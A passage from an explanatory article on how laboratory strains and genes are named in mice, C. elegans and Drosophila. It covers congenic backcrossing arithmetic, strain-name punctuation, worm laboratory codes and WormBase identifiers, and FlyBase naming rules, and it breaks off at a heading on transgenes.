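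This gives 1/32, or about 3.1%, at N5 and 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, at N10. Since the late 1990s, the committee has allowed breeders to use a congenic name from N5, though it calls the strain an "incipient congenic" at that stage. A strain is fully congenic at N10. Hummel's diabetes mice went through five cycles of crossing, so they would now just qualify for a congenic name.

More genes still have a donor copy than these percentages suggest. An unlinked gene has one with probability (1/2)^(N-1), twice the donor share, because its other copy always comes from the host. If all of the roughly 21,600 protein-coding genes in the mouse were unlinked to the mutation, an average of about 1,350 would still have a donor copy at N5 and about 42 at N10, though many of those copies would be identical to the host's. Individual mice vary around these averages. Despite the difference, a strain at N5 and one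 at N10 can have names of exactly the same form.

DNA close to the mutation is much harder to remove. Breeders keep only the offspring that inherit the mutation, and neighbouring DNA on the same chromosome comes with it unless the two copies of the chromosome exchange pieces at a point in between. Geneticists measure genetic distance in centimorgans (cM). Two points 1 cM apart are separated in about 1% of egg or sperm cells. A donor gene 1 cM from the mutation has about a 91% chance (0.99^9) of remaining at N10, compared with one in 512 for an unlinked gene.

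The average length of the surviving donor segment is 200(1 - (1/2)^N)/N centimorgans, which is close to 200/N after the first few generations:

| Generation | Donor share at unlinked genes | Average donor segment around the mutation |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 3.1% | 39 cM |
| N10 | 0.1% | 20 cM |
| N20 | 0.0001% | 10 cM |
| N100 | Effectively zero | 2 cM |

Based on the last row, Peirce (2001) remarks in *Looking at Old Tools in New Ways* that probably nobody has ever removed all the neighbouring genes by simple backcrossing. So if a congenic mouse differs from its host strain, a donor gene near the mutation may be the cause. Benavides and colleagues cite an estimate by Berghe and colleagues that almost a thousand protein-coding genes could behave abnormally in the donor segments of congenic lines made from the widely used 129 family of strains.

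DNA tests help with both problems. Breeders can test 100 to 300 positions across the genome and choose the carriers with the least donor DNA for the next mating. This "speed congenic" method reaches about 99% host DNA by N4, compared with an average of 93.7% for ordinary backcrossing. Breeders can also look for a mouse in which the chromosome has exchanged pieces close to one side of the mutation, then look for an exchange on the other side in the next generation.

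The committee counts a speed congenic as fully congenic when its share of unlinked donor DNA is below 0.01%. Taken literally, that limit is about a tenth of the share left after ten ordinary generations. The percentage sign may be a mistake, since the same document gives the limit for ordinary congenics as 0.01, without the sign.

### A period or a semicolon

The punctuation in a strain name shows how breeders combined the stocks:

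| Punctuation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyphen alone | The mutation arose in, or researchers made it in, this inbred strain | C57BL/6J-Aqp2[cph] |
| Period | Congenic: host strain first, then donor | B6.129P2-B2m[tm1Unc]/Dcr |
| Semicolon | Mixed background from two strains | B6;129P2-Ackr4[tm1Dgen]/Mmnc |
| Colon after a laboratory code | Outbred stock, which breeders deliberately keep varied | Tac:ICR |

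The strains in the first row are called coisogenic. The mutation never passed through another strain, so it has no donor segment around it, and the ordinary inbred strain is a nearly ideal control, although mutations elsewhere in the genome are still possible.

Linder calls the difference between a semicolon and a period in a strain name "subtle but critical". B6;129-Trp53[tm1Tyj] and B6.129S2-Trp53[tm1Tyj] carry the same mutation, but the period means that breeders have backcrossed the second strain to C57BL/6J for at least five generations. A semicolon can mean anything from an even mixture of two strains to a line at N4 with only about 6% donor DNA.

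The symbol Cg replaces the donor's symbol if a mutation's origin is unknown or mixed, or if a strain has several mutations from different donors. Parentheses enclose the symbol of an intermediate strain that may have contributed DNA. In C3.129P2(B6)-B2m[tm1Unc]/Dcr, the mutation came from 129P2 and passed through a stock that was partly C57BL/6 before breeders moved it onto C3H.

The name of the standard diabetes mouse, BKS.Cg-Dock7[m] +/+ Lepr[db]/J, also follows these rules. BKS is the host, C57BLKS, and Cg marks the complex donor origin. The plus signs stand for normal copies of the two genes, and their positions around the slash show that the two mutations are on opposite copies of the same chromosome. A mouse with this genotype therefore has one normal copy of Lepr and does not have the disease, although its strain name includes the diabetes mutation.

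### One name, part by part

B6;129P2-Ackr4[tm1Dgen]/Mmnc is the committee's own example of a mixed-background name:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B6 | The host strain, C57BL/6J |
| ; | A mixed background |
| 129P2 | The donor strain, 129P2/OlaHsd, which supplied the embryonic stem cells |
| Ackr4 | The altered gene |
| tm1Dgen | The first targeted mutation of that gene by the company Deltagen |
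| /Mmnc | The University of North Carolina branch of a US repository network, which bred the line |

The "P2" in this name comes from an earlier correction. Geneticists found more variation among 129 mice than genetic drift could explain, so they divided the mice into several strains, as Linder recounts. P marks the parental lineage, S and T mark lineages that carried particular mutations, and X marks a strain with known contamination. The former 129/OlaHsd became 129P2/OlaHsd, and 129/SvJ became 129X1/SvJ. Before the change, papers often gave the source of stem cells simply as "129/Sv", which led researchers to choose 129/SvJ mice as the match, although these were the most genetically distinct of the group.

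Even a correct name omits the proportions of the two strains, the number of generations since they were crossed, and whether a particular mouse has one mutant copy or two. A reader also cannot assume from the name that the line is inbred.

Mouse Genome Informatics' *Ackr4tm1Dgen Targeted Allele Detail* identifies the stem cell line as E14 and explains that Deltagen deleted part of Ackr4 and inserted a bacterial gene, lacZ, whose product shows where Ackr4 is normally active. The mutation seems to do little harm, since the database's *Phenotypes associated with this allele* reports no significant differences in organs, blood or body weight between mice with two mutant copies and normal mice of the same age and sex.

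The name also depends on the current gene symbol. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Ackr4 Gene Detail* lists seven synonyms for Ackr4, including Ccrl1 and CCR11. If a gene gets a new official symbol, every strain name that contains one of its alleles has to change, even though the mice stay the same.

### Names that fit badly

Some names are much longer than the diabetes mouse's. One congenic strain with five altered genes is named NOD.Cg-Prkdc[scid] H2-K1[tm1Bpe] H2-Ab1[em1Mvw] H2-D1[tm1Bpe] Il2rg[tm1Wjl]/Sz. The alleles appear in chromosomal order, so two laboratories should write them the same way. The only information about the donors is "Cg". The committee lets authors abbreviate a strain name once they have given it in full.

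At the other extreme, the label STOCK covers lines with more than two parent strains or with an unknown or non-inbred ancestor. STOCK ey4/BOC mice, for example, carry a mutation called eyeless 4, which arose in a strain that already had a targeted mutation and traces of several backgrounds. Researchers removed the targeted mutation by crossing to C57BL/6J once or twice, then mated siblings for many years. This history does not fit the usual format, so the label STOCK is accurate, but a reader learns almost nothing about the background from it. If a STOCK line becomes inbred over time, the committee strongly recommends a proper strain name but does not require one, so some mice labelled STOCK are inbred.

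A few old names that break the rules are still in use. DBA/1 and DBA/2 are written like substrains of DBA, but the committee treats them as separate strains. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Inbred Strains of Mice* explains that breeders crossed DBA substrains in 1929–30 and derived new lines from the offspring. DBA/1 and DBA/2 differ at eight or more known genes, probably too many for new mutations to account for. The Jackson Laboratory's nomenclature guide still describes DBA/1J and DBA/2J as substrains. The slash in BALB/c is another exception, since BALB/c is the name of the whole strain.

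The committee also made an exception for some mice from the large knockout projects KOMP and EUCOMM. These mice descended from three branches of C57BL/6, one of which supplied the stem cells, another the test crosses, and the third the colony background. The usual rule for more than two parent strains would have labelled them STOCK, hiding how closely related the three branches were, so the committee allowed names such as B6Brd;B6Dnk;B6N-Tyr[c-Brd] Jph3[tm1a(KOMP)Wtsi]/Mbp, with the colony background first and the stem cell strain last. It no longer approves this format, but its guidelines still explain it because people need to read the names already given.

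### Names from production records and DNA tests

Because strain names follow fixed rules, a computer can write many of them. The European repository network INFRAFRONTIER does this for mice from large knockout projects. Its software takes the stem cell clone, mutant allele, genetic background and distribution centre from the projects' tracking records, and an algorithm combines the allele and the contributing backgrounds into a name (*INFRAFRONTIER*, 2014). Staff revise the algorithm when the production procedure changes. In August 2014, the knockout projects accounted for 2,052 of the network's 4,178 strains.

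The other half came mostly from individual laboratories, whose records are less uniform. These laboratories filled in an 11-step online form with menus of common backgrounds and stem cell lines, and curators then corrected and completed the entries. The automatic method works best when breeders follow one procedure thousands of times. It also repeats any mistake in the tracking records, because the software works only from those records.

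The international catalogue of mouse strains combines names from many repositories. Eppig, Motenko and colleagues (2015), in *The International Mouse Strain Resource (IMSR)*, describe how software compares each submitted file with the mouse database and replaces outdated symbols where it can. Many errors are too unclear for software to correct, so the catalogue displays those names unchanged and marks each one as correct, incorrect or unreviewed. Curators send corrections back, but the repository has to update its own records. Authors can also cite a strain by its permanent identifier. For example, INFRAFRONTIER's *strain details* lists C57BL/6NCrl-Ccr1[em1(IMPC)Ccpcz]/Ph with the identifier RRID:IMSR_EM:13051.

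All these methods depend on correct breeding records. The committee now also lets breeders consider DNA test results when they name a strain, particularly if the recorded history is complicated, missing or contradicted by the results. One such test, the MiniMUGA array, estimates how much of a mouse's genome comes from each background and can detect particular commercial substrains, according to *The updated mouse universal genotyping array bioinformatic pipeline improves genetic QC*. A laboratory that has lost its breeding records can therefore recover much of a line's ancestry. However, the array tests a fixed set of positions, so it will usually miss new mutations in the colony.

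## C. elegans: names built from laboratory codes and serial numbers

Geneticists who study the roundworm Caenorhabditis elegans put much less information into a strain's name than mouse geneticists do. A typical name is CB3270, a laboratory's code followed by a number. Readers have to look up which mutations the strain carries. But a laboratory can name a new strain without asking anyone, and later discoveries about the worm's genes don't make the name wrong.

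C. elegans is a worm about a millimetre long that grows from egg to adult in three or four days. The biologist Sydney Brenner chose it in the 1960s to study how genes shape a nervous system. Most of the worms are hermaphrodites that fertilize themselves, so a single animal can found a population. These populations tend to become genetically uniform without the planned inbreeding that mice need (Corsi, Wightman and Chalfie, 2015, *A Transparent Window into Biology*). Worms also survive freezing, so a laboratory can store a strain for decades.

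### Brenner's numbered mutants

*The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Brenner, 1974) described about 300 mutants and about 100 genes. Brenner had treated worms with a chemical that causes mutations and picked out descendants that moved or looked odd. He identified each mutant by the letter E and a number, such as E677, whereas mouse geneticists had invented descriptive names such as "wobbly" and "trembler". He sorted the mutants into a few broad categories and numbered the genes within each. The largest category, "uncoordinated" or unc, covered every detectable defect in movement, from a slight irregularity to paralysis. Most of these defects were very hard to describe, so a broad label was also more accurate than a specific one.

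Even broad labels can overlap, so a gene's name could depend on which test a researcher tried first. Brenner also looked for worms that resisted tetramisole, a drug that kills parasitic worms, and found four genes, which he named tmr-1 to tmr-4. Worms with mutations in three of them also moved badly. Crosses showed that these three were unc-38, unc-63 and unc-29, which Brenner had already found by looking for clumsy worms.

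### The 1979 agreement

Twenty-three laboratories were working on the worm's genetics by 1979. Representatives of all of them agreed on a common system, which Horvitz, Brenner and colleagues (1979) set out in *A Uniform Genetic Nomenclature for the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. The system kept most of Brenner's scheme but changed it so that many laboratories could use it at once without their names conflicting.

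They wanted names that people could type, so they avoided superscripts, subscripts and Greek letters, and put the allele in parentheses on the same line as the gene, as in unc-4(e120). To prevent two laboratories from giving the same name to different things, they also set up registries for gene, mutation and strain names. Robert Herman at the University of Minnesota ran the central registry.

Because worm names are plain text and avoid ordinary words, software can also pick them out of published papers with little ambiguity (Tuli, Daul and Schedl, 2018). *Caenorhabditis nomenclature*, the paper that makes this point, also repeats a remark by Jonathan Hodgkin, who wrote the agreement with three others, that the printed hyphen in names like unc-4 is about a millimetre long, the same as the worm.

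### How to read mec-7(e1506) and CB3270

Each laboratory receives two codes, a lowercase one for alleles and an uppercase one for strains. The Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where Brenner worked, had e and CB. H. Robert Horvitz's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has n and MT. Corsi and colleagues use these two names as examples:

| Part | Meaning |
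|---|---|
| mec | A class of genes whose mutants have an abnormal sense of touch ("mechanosensory abnormality") |
| 7 | The seventh gene in that class |
| e | The Cambridge laboratory's allele code |
| 1506 | The mutation's number in that laboratory's series |
| CB | The Cambridge laboratory's strain code |
| 3270 | The strain's number in a separate series |

Laboratories need both series because one mutation can be in several strains and one strain can carry several mutations. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center (CGC) stores worm strains and sends them to researchers. Its *Variation Information* lists two strains with the mutation e1342. CB1472 carries only mec-6(e1342), and CB2216 also carries dpy-5(e61), a mutation that makes worms short and fat, or "dumpy".

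A strain can also combine mutations from different laboratories. WormBase's *Revised Nomenclature*, the current rules from the worm researchers' main database, gives the example of MT688, a name researchers can use instead of the full genotype, unc-32(e189) +/+ lin-12(n137) III; him-5(e1467) V. The strain code shows that Horvitz's laboratory built the strain, and the allele codes show that one mutation came from the same laboratory and the other two from Cambridge. The Roman numerals identify chromosomes, and the plus signs mark normal copies of genes, as they do in mice.

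Horvitz and colleagues required a new name for every new strain, even one with the same known mutations as an existing strain. They gave no reason, but two such strains may well differ in ways nobody has noticed.

### Unique names without anyone's approval

As in mice, registered codes let laboratories number their alleles without consulting one another. Every allele name is unique as long as the registry gives each code to only one laboratory and each laboratory uses each number only once.

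An allele code also may not end in i, l or o, because readers could take that letter for the first digit of the number that follows. If one laboratory had the code "al" and another had "a", a reader could easily mistake al5 for a15.

Each worm laboratory numbers its mutations in a single series across all genes, so e1506 is a complete name, whereas a mouse superscript such as tm1Unc also needs its gene symbol. Worm researchers can therefore name a mutation on the day they find it, before anyone knows which gene it is in.

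This saves central curators a great deal of work. *From nematode to Nobel* (Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of Horvitz's laboratory have made tens of thousands of strains and deposited 917 of them at the CGC. No curator had to approve names for the rest, most of which probably interested nobody outside the laboratory. But if another group asks for one of these strains, the strain already has a name that no other laboratory could have used.

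The guarantee depends on good records within each laboratory. If two students at MIT both wrote n500 on their plates, nobody at the registry would know. Tuli and colleagues make the head of the laboratory responsible for tracking its names and the worms they refer to.

Authors can also undo the guarantee by shortening a name. *Keeping neurons in shape with fats*, a primer on a paper by Park and colleagues, gives the example of juEx1, a piece of added DNA that a worm carries outside its chromosomes. The letters ju stand for the Chisholm laboratory and Ex for "extrachromosomal". Park and colleagues left out the laboratory code in names of this kind, which turns juEx1 into Ex1. Readers of that paper can probably follow this, but every worm laboratory may have its own Ex1.

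### When a gene's name changes

Horvitz and colleagues give this rule for alleles: "Mutations are never renamed." A gene's name may change when researchers learn more about it, but the allele keeps its original letters and number.

Brenner listed unc-60 and unc-66 as separate genes, with E723 and E677 as their reference mutants. By 1979 geneticists had concluded that they were one gene and kept the lower-numbered name, unc-60. In the new notation, the allele once listed under unc-66 became unc-60(e677). Someone who looks up e677 can find it without knowing that the genes were merged.

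Geneticists still rename genes without renaming their alleles. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center lists an allele as sqt-3(sc8) and notes that the gene was formerly called rol-4. The old name stood for "roller" and the new one for "squat", although worms with sc8 still roll to the left. In another of the centre's records, *Strain Information*, the gene formerly called mat-2 is now apc-1, but its allele is still ax2012.

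Stable allele names are also useful before a gene has a name. In 2002, geneticists discussed how to name genes in related worms such as Caenorhabditis briggsae. One proposal was to give each newly found dumpy gene the next free dpy number. Hodgkin (2002), in the email *Re: nema genetic nomenclature*, objected that such a gene might turn out to be the C. briggsae version of a known gene, such as dpy-3, and would then have two names. He suggested writing dpy(e2831) until researchers identified the gene. The allele name is enough to make this name unique, so researchers could safely publish it.

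Horvitz and colleagues applied similar reasoning to large changes in chromosomes, whose names do contain a description, such as Dp for "duplication" in mnDp2. Once researchers have published such a name, they must keep it even if they later find that another category fits better, so the description may not be the best one.

### Gene names and their keepers

Worm geneticists coordinate gene names more closely than names that each laboratory numbers on its own, because several laboratories can find mutations in the same gene and should use the same name for it. A gene name is usually three or four letters, a hyphen and a number, as in unc-30. The letters stand for the gene's class, and one laboratory manages the numbers in each class.

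In 1979 the Cambridge laboratory looked after 20 of the 31 classes. A researcher elsewhere who found a new uncoordinated mutant first had to test whether its mutation was in a known gene. If it wasn't, the researcher could ask Cambridge for the next unc number. Laboratories could also give a small block of numbers to another group that needed several.

The 1979 rules kept class names general, so that later alleles would be less likely to contradict them. A gene that affects how worms respond to the drug levamisole is a lev gene, not a "levamisole resistance" gene, because another allele might make the worms more sensitive. For the same reason, worm geneticists don't mark dominant mutations with capital letters, although mouse geneticists do for genes they know only from a mutant.

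When researchers began to find genes by reading DNA, they also named genes after the proteins they encode, such as mlc-3 for "myosin light chain". The number of gene classes passed 1,100 by 2002 and later reached about 2,500. *WormBase 2024* (Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues, 2024) reports that curators now prefer to name a worm gene after its human counterpart if someone has characterized the human gene, which helps outsiders recognize the worm gene. Curators have occasionally changed established names too, such as when they renamed daf-21 as hsp-90 after several researchers asked them to.

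Researchers can delete a gene before they know what it does. A limited number of genes deleted this way received temporary names beginning with tag, for "temporarily assigned gene name". WormBase replaces a tag name when it has enough information for a proper one, but the allele name is permanent. For example, the deletion ok615 removes parts of two neighbouring genes, and its genotype is rad-54&tag-157(ok615). If tag-157 is renamed, the allele will still be called ok615.

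WormBase discourages gene names based only on RNA interference (RNAi), in which researchers give worms double-stranded RNA that matches a gene to reduce the gene's activity without changing its DNA. WormBase doesn't state a reason, but it notes that large RNAi screens may detect only conspicuous effects. A name based on such a screen could easily miss what the gene mainly does. Because RNAi creates no mutation, the treated worms get no allele number, and researchers write mog-4(RNAi) instead.

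Sometimes two groups name the same gene before anyone notices. If both names are in the same class, the 1979 rule is to keep the lower number. Otherwise it gives four criteria, generally in this order:

1. The name with more alleles
2. The name from the more common class
3. The name that refers to the more easily observed trait
4. The name published first

Publication date comes last, whereas fly geneticists give it much more weight. WormBase now advises against changing established names and wants all the laboratories concerned to approve any change whenever possible.

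In 2024, 10,838 of the worm's 19,984 protein-coding genes had a name of this kind, and researchers had been adding about 180 a year. A curator can check that many new names a year by hand, but checking every new mutation and strain would be a much larger job.

### Second mutations and the frozen reference strain

A gene that already has a mutation can acquire another. In WormBase's example, unc-17(e245e2608), the first mutation, e245, damaged the gene, and the second, e2608, partly restored its function. Their names are written together without a space because both mutations are in the same copy of the gene. The names follow the order in which the mutations occurred. Mouse geneticists show this order with a decimal for some engineered alleles. But if worm researchers use CRISPR to alter an allele they engineered earlier, the result gets an ordinary new allele number.

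The two mutations may come from different laboratories. Corsi and colleagues describe a hypothetical allele, e1498u124r, in which a mutation from a laboratory with the code u reverses the effect of a Cambridge mutation. The r stands for "revertant". Such suffixes are optional and don't affect a mutation's identity. For example, e1324ts and e1324 are the same allele, and the ts is a reminder that its effect depends on temperature.

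Every worm genotype is a list of differences from one reference strain, called N2. Brenner founded N2 with the offspring of a single hermaphrodite from a Bristol strain he had received. His colleague John Sulston discovered that worms could survive in liquid nitrogen if first cooled slowly in glycerol. Brenner then kept frozen stocks of his mutants, with a master copy in one refrigerator and two more in another. WormBase now defines the normal, or wild-type, version of each gene as the one in the N2 worms that the CGC and other sites keep frozen.

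Worm names can be so short mainly because almost all the mutants known in 1979 descended from the N2 strain, so researchers could leave the genetic background out of the name and readers would assume N2. They have to name the background only when it differs. For example, qqIR1(X, CB4856>N2) is a stretch of the X chromosome that the Kruglyak laboratory bred from a Hawaiian strain, CB4856, into N2. Mouse geneticists have many standard strains and no such default.

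A genotype can list only known differences. Worm stocks drift genetically just as mouse colonies do, so a laboratory that has grown its own N2 stock for years may have worms that differ slightly from the original strain. WormBase therefore recommends keeping strains frozen. Ambros and colleagues report that worms frozen for more than 40 years are still viable, and that the CGC stores a complete copy of its collection in Colorado in case of a disaster in Minnesota.

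### Why WormBase added gene identifiers

The gene names worked well until researchers sequenced the worm's genome and had to match thousands of predicted genes with the ones they knew from mutants. In *What's in a (gene) name?* (2026), a project manager at WormBase in the early 2000s recalls the confusion. Researchers had named each predicted gene after the piece of DNA it was on and numbered the genes in order, so T10A3.1 was the first gene on piece T10A3 and T10A3.2 was the next. A gene found later between numbers 3 and 4 might become number 12, and the numbers then no longer followed the order of the genes.

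The predictions could also be wrong, and two predicted genes might turn out to be one. Because the pieces of DNA overlapped, researchers sometimes predicted the same gene twice under unrelated names. T10A3.1, unc-10 and rim-1 were all names for the same gene. Two groups had also used the name twk-18 for different genes.

In 2004, WormBase introduced a permanent identifier for every gene, made up of "WBGene" and eight digits. The gene unc-10, for example, was assigned WBGene00006750. Like the mouse identifiers, the identifier doesn't describe the gene, and its fixed length makes it easier for software to handle. Eight digits allow for almost 100 million genes. The highest number in WormBase's last release, in July 2025, was 311,061, which belonged to a gene from a worm species other than C. elegans.

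WormBase promises that a gene will keep its identifier even if its structure changes, but this is difficult when a gene is split. If curators decide that one gene is really two, the gene at the 5' end, where the cell starts reading the DNA, usually keeps the original identifier, and the other gets a new one. A paper published before the split may therefore cite the original identifier for an effect that belongs to the gene with the new one. WormBase records each change in the gene's history, but readers have to know to look there.

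Such changes are fairly common. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Gene Expression Changes* reports that WormBase altered the structure of more than 650 genes between November 2005 and March 2009, and that in a fifth of these cases a gene disappeared. C03B8.1 later disappeared when curators merged it into C03B8.3. Older papers still use the discarded name, so anyone who compares their gene lists with new ones has to convert it.

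WormBase later built a tool for this, the Gene Name Sanitizer. According to *WormBase in 2022*, users can submit a mixed list of names, such as unc-4, F26C11.2 and ceh-4, and get back the current identifiers. All three names refer to the same gene.

### What the short names cost

The name e1342 shows only where the mutation came from, not what changed in the DNA, how researchers caused the mutation, or how severe its effect is. The CGC's record gives the mutation's position on chromosome I and classifies it as a substitution. If one laboratory finds a mutation and another deliberately recreates it, WormBase recommends separate allele names, so readers have to compare the two records to learn that the changes match.

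A wrong digit is as hard to spot in an allele name as in a database identifier, but the gene name provides a partial check. If someone miscopies mec-7(e1506) as mec-7(e1560), a reader can look up e1560 and see whether it belongs to mec-7. This is a good reason to follow the rule that the full form should appear at least once.

Laboratory codes have become longer as the number of laboratories has grown. The 1979 rules allowed one or two letters in an allele code. With i, l and o excluded from the last position, that gives 621 codes (23 with one letter and 598 with two). More than 1,600 laboratories now have codes, so many need a third letter, which adds another 15,548 possibilities. Two notices from WormBase (2015) list 35 new laboratories, all with three-letter allele codes and 32 with three-letter strain codes.

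Capitalization also matters more in the new codes. In the 2015 lists, LTM is the strain code of Levi Morran's laboratory at Emory University, but ltm is the allele code of Lesley MacNeil's laboratory at McMaster University. LTM5 would therefore be a strain from Morran's laboratory and ltm5 a mutation from MacNeil's, and software that ignores capitalization could confuse them.

Finally, a code identifies the laboratory a worm came from, which may have moved since. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center's *FAQ* (2026) explains that only the head of a laboratory can receive a code and keeps it after moving to another institution. Researchers who leave to start their own group need a new one. Robert Waterston, for example, kept the code st when he moved from St. Louis to Seattle. The code e belonged to the Cambridge laboratory in 1979, with Sulston as the contact, but now belongs to Hodgkin's laboratory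 in Oxford, so a reader can't tell from the letter alone whether a mutation was found in Cambridge or Oxford. To request a worm, a researcher should check the registry or the CGC.

### One person in charge of names

Don Riddle and Mark Edgley at the CGC managed the worm's names from 1979 to 1992. Hodgkin then did the job for 21 years, for which Tuli and colleagues called him the "nomenclature czar". He worked under a contract with the CGC until May 2007 and then for WormBase (2007). During those years, researchers finished the genome sequence, and the naming system became a central part of the database. His 2002 email about dpy-34 shows that he had to judge both whether a proposed name was free and whether the evidence was good enough to name the gene at all.

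Tim Schedl of Washington University in St. Louis succeeded him in 2013 as nomenclature "coordinator and arbiter", in the words of WormBase (2013). Schedl still curates worm gene names, and laboratories also apply to the nomenclature office for their codes. Researchers can reserve a new class name in confidence before they publish. WormBase has delegated the approval of gene names for a related worm, Pristionchus pacificus, to Ralf Sommer, who works on that species in Germany.

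The office now has less support. Sternberg and colleagues reported in 2024 that WormBase's funding had fallen to less than half its 2010 level, before adjusting for inflation. WormBase's data and naming work are moving to the Alliance of Genome Resources, the consortium that also includes the mouse database. If nobody did this work, laboratories that already have codes could keep naming mutations and strains as before, but new laboratories would have nowhere to get a code, and nobody would have the authority to decide between two names for one gene.

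## Drosophila: the first published name usually stands

Researchers who find a new gene in the fruit fly Drosophila melanogaster can name it without anyone's approval. The first published name normally becomes official, and FlyBase, the fly researchers' main database, settles any conflicts afterwards. This gives fly geneticists more freedom than mouse and worm geneticists have, but it leaves more for FlyBase's curators to sort out.

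FlyBase's *Genetic nomenclature for Drosophila melanogaster* traces its rules back about 85 years, long before the database existed, and takes them mainly from a catalogue that Lindsley and Zimm published in 1992. According to FlyBase's reference manual (2005), the earlier catalogues, from 1944 and 1968, listed mutations, whereas the 1992 edition mostly listed genes. FlyBase also organizes its records by gene. Many of the names it inherited break the current rules, and it warns researchers not to use them to justify new names that do the same.

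### How FlyBase chooses a name

When a gene has several names, FlyBase's current rules normally favour the one that appeared first in a peer-reviewed research paper. No other kind of publication counts, so if one group announces a name at a conference or in a preprint, FlyBase can still choose a different name that another group publishes in a journal first. This rule lets curators check publication dates instead of judging which name is better. The drawback is that the first paper on a gene often has the least evidence about what the gene does.

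A name must also be unique and inoffensive, and it should allude to the gene's function, its mutant phenotype or some other relevant feature. FlyBase prohibits names that contain a gene's coordinates in the genome sequence, presumably because the coordinates shift when researchers revise the sequence. Otherwise, curators use the authors' choice whenever they can, which helps explain why a gene that flies need for normal learning is called "dunce".

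FlyBase can replace the first published name if researchers clearly prefer another. It may also rename a gene if the name breaks the current rules, if readers could easily confuse it with another gene's name, or if a family of related genes needs consistent names. FlyBase (2009) keeps a record of the changes made for these reasons, which covered 4,164 genes by March 2026. Many of those changes probably made names consistent within gene families and did not replace a well-known name.

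Competing names for the same gene are common, and FlyBase's curators suspect that researchers sometimes add a second name on purpose. They quote the biologist Keith Yamamoto: "Scientists would rather use each other's toothbrushes than each other's nomenclature." Many other synonyms are variant spellings, such as a first letter capitalized in one paper and lowercase in another. FlyBase keeps all synonyms and asks researchers not to reuse a retired symbol for a new gene.

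### Placeholders

Some genes need a symbol before anyone knows what they do. When researchers sequenced the fly genome, they gave each newly predicted gene the letters CG, for "computed gene", and a number. FlyBase uses this as the gene's symbol until someone publishes a meaningful one. For example, CG8094 became Hex-C, and the old number is now a synonym. A CG number doesn't gain priority, however many papers have used it.

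Other placeholders contain a little information. The l in l(2)k05007 means the mutation is lethal, and the 2 means it is on chromosome 2. Geneticists later showed that the mutation was in the gene CycE, so they renamed it CycE[k05007]. They kept k05007 as a superscript, much as mouse geneticists kept "db" in Lepr[db]. A descriptive placeholder can become permanent if the first peer-reviewed paper to characterize the gene keeps it, or if researchers clearly favour it.

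### What the first letter records

The first letter of a fly gene symbol is lowercase if researchers first named the gene for a recessive phenotype. It is a capital if they first named it for a dominant phenotype, for what its normal protein does, or after a related gene in another species. Bar (B) takes its name from a dominant eye defect and Hex-C from an enzyme, so a capital doesn't show that a mutation is dominant.

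A gene's first letter keeps its case even when later discoveries about the gene's mutants make it misleading. The gene dunce had the symbol dnc, and the lowercase d suggests that a fly needs two mutant copies to show a defect. Researchers found the gene through mutants that did badly in learning tests, such as one in which flies have to avoid an odour previously paired with an electric shock. But FlyBase's *Gene* record for Pde4 (2026), as the gene is now called, includes a 1983 finding that females with only one mutant copy also have poor memories.

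The gene Krüppel (Kr) has the opposite problem. Its capital K would lead a reader to expect one mutant copy to cause most of the damage, but the most severe effect is recessive. According to FlyBase's *Gene* record for Kr (2026), adult flies with one mutant copy occasionally lack a leg or a wing, which would justify the capital. Embryos with two mutant copies develop without a run of segments in the middle of the body, and they die.

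Researchers can correct this impression for individual alleles by adding a superscript. The D in ci[D] marks a dominant allele of a gene named for a recessive phenotype, and the r in Hn[r] marks a recessive allele of a gene named for a dominant one. This works only if someone has studied the allele closely enough to know whether it is dominant or recessive. Worm geneticists avoided the problem by not using capitals for dominance.

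The capital can also indicate a protein. Fly researchers often write the protein made by the gene hh as Hh. In a printed paper, italics distinguish the gene from the protein, but italics are usually lost in spreadsheets and emails, so the two are harder to tell apart.

### Keeping a genotype readable

Fly researchers often combine many mutations in one stock, and the stock's label has to show which mutations are on which chromosome. For example, the genotype y[1] w[1] f[1]/y[1] f[1] describes a fly with mutations in three genes on the same chromosome. Both copies of the chromosome carry y[1] and f[1], but only one carries w[1]. If both copies carried all three mutations, researchers would write the list once, as y[1] w[1] f[1].

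A reader or a computer program can work this out because FlyBase reserves certain characters for particular uses:

| Character | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Separates genes on the same chromosome | y[1] w[1] |
| / | Separates the two copies of a chromosome | cn[1]/cn[+] |
| ; | Separates different chromosomes | bw[1]; e[s]; ey[1] |
| \ | Separates a species code from its gene | Hsap\BMP4 |
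| { } | Enclose a transposon or transgene | P{lacW} |
| [ ] | Mark a superscript in plain text | sc[1] |
| * | Marks something unidentified | w[*] |

Gene symbols can't contain any of these characters, because if a symbol included a space or a slash, readers couldn't tell where one gene ended and the next began. By convention, the chromosome from the mother is written first, so cn[1]/cn[+] and cn[+]/cn[1] flies carry the same alleles but come from opposite crosses.

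Long genotypes are easier to read if each part is short, so FlyBase prefers allele symbols of no more than three characters, with consecutive numbers where possible. Unlike worm alleles, fly alleles don't need a laboratory code. This saves space, but two laboratories can easily choose the same number for different alleles of one gene, so someone has to catch the duplicates. FlyBase also doesn't allow an allele symbol to include other parts of the genotype in which the mutation arose, because readers would assume the connection mattered.

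The first allele of a gene should have an explicit 1, as in sc[1]. Fly geneticists used to write only sc, which could mean either the gene or its first allele, and mouse geneticists once had a similar habit. When FlyBase's curators entered the old fly literature, they had to guess which meaning an author intended, and they took a symbol with no number as allele 1 where that seemed reasonable. They also assigned the number 1 arbitrarily when the 1992 catalogue described a gene but didn't specify any allele. Some alleles were therefore numbered 1 by a curator many years after the original experiment.

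An asterisk marks an unknown allele. For example, w[*] means that a fly has an unidentified mutant allele of the white gene. Writing only w is riskier, because a reader used to older papers might take it for w[1]. Researchers can also use the asterisk for an unidentified gene, such as when they know only that a chromosome carries a lethal mutation.

The letters rv mark a revertant, an allele that has wholly or partly returned to normal. D[4rv32] is the 32nd revertant of the allele D[4], so its symbol shows its origin and the later change. But a fly can also lose a dominant phenotype because the whole mutant gene has disappeared. If at least one neighbouring gene is missing too, FlyBase classifies the change as a deletion, not as an allele. An example is Df(2L)Scorv4, where Df stands for "deficiency" and 2L for the left arm of chromosome 2.

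Despite these rules, FlyBase accepts a few nicknames that fly researchers understand better than the correct symbols. One is w[67c23], which looks like an ordinary allele of white but refers to a deletion, Df(1)w67c23.

### How to read a transgene

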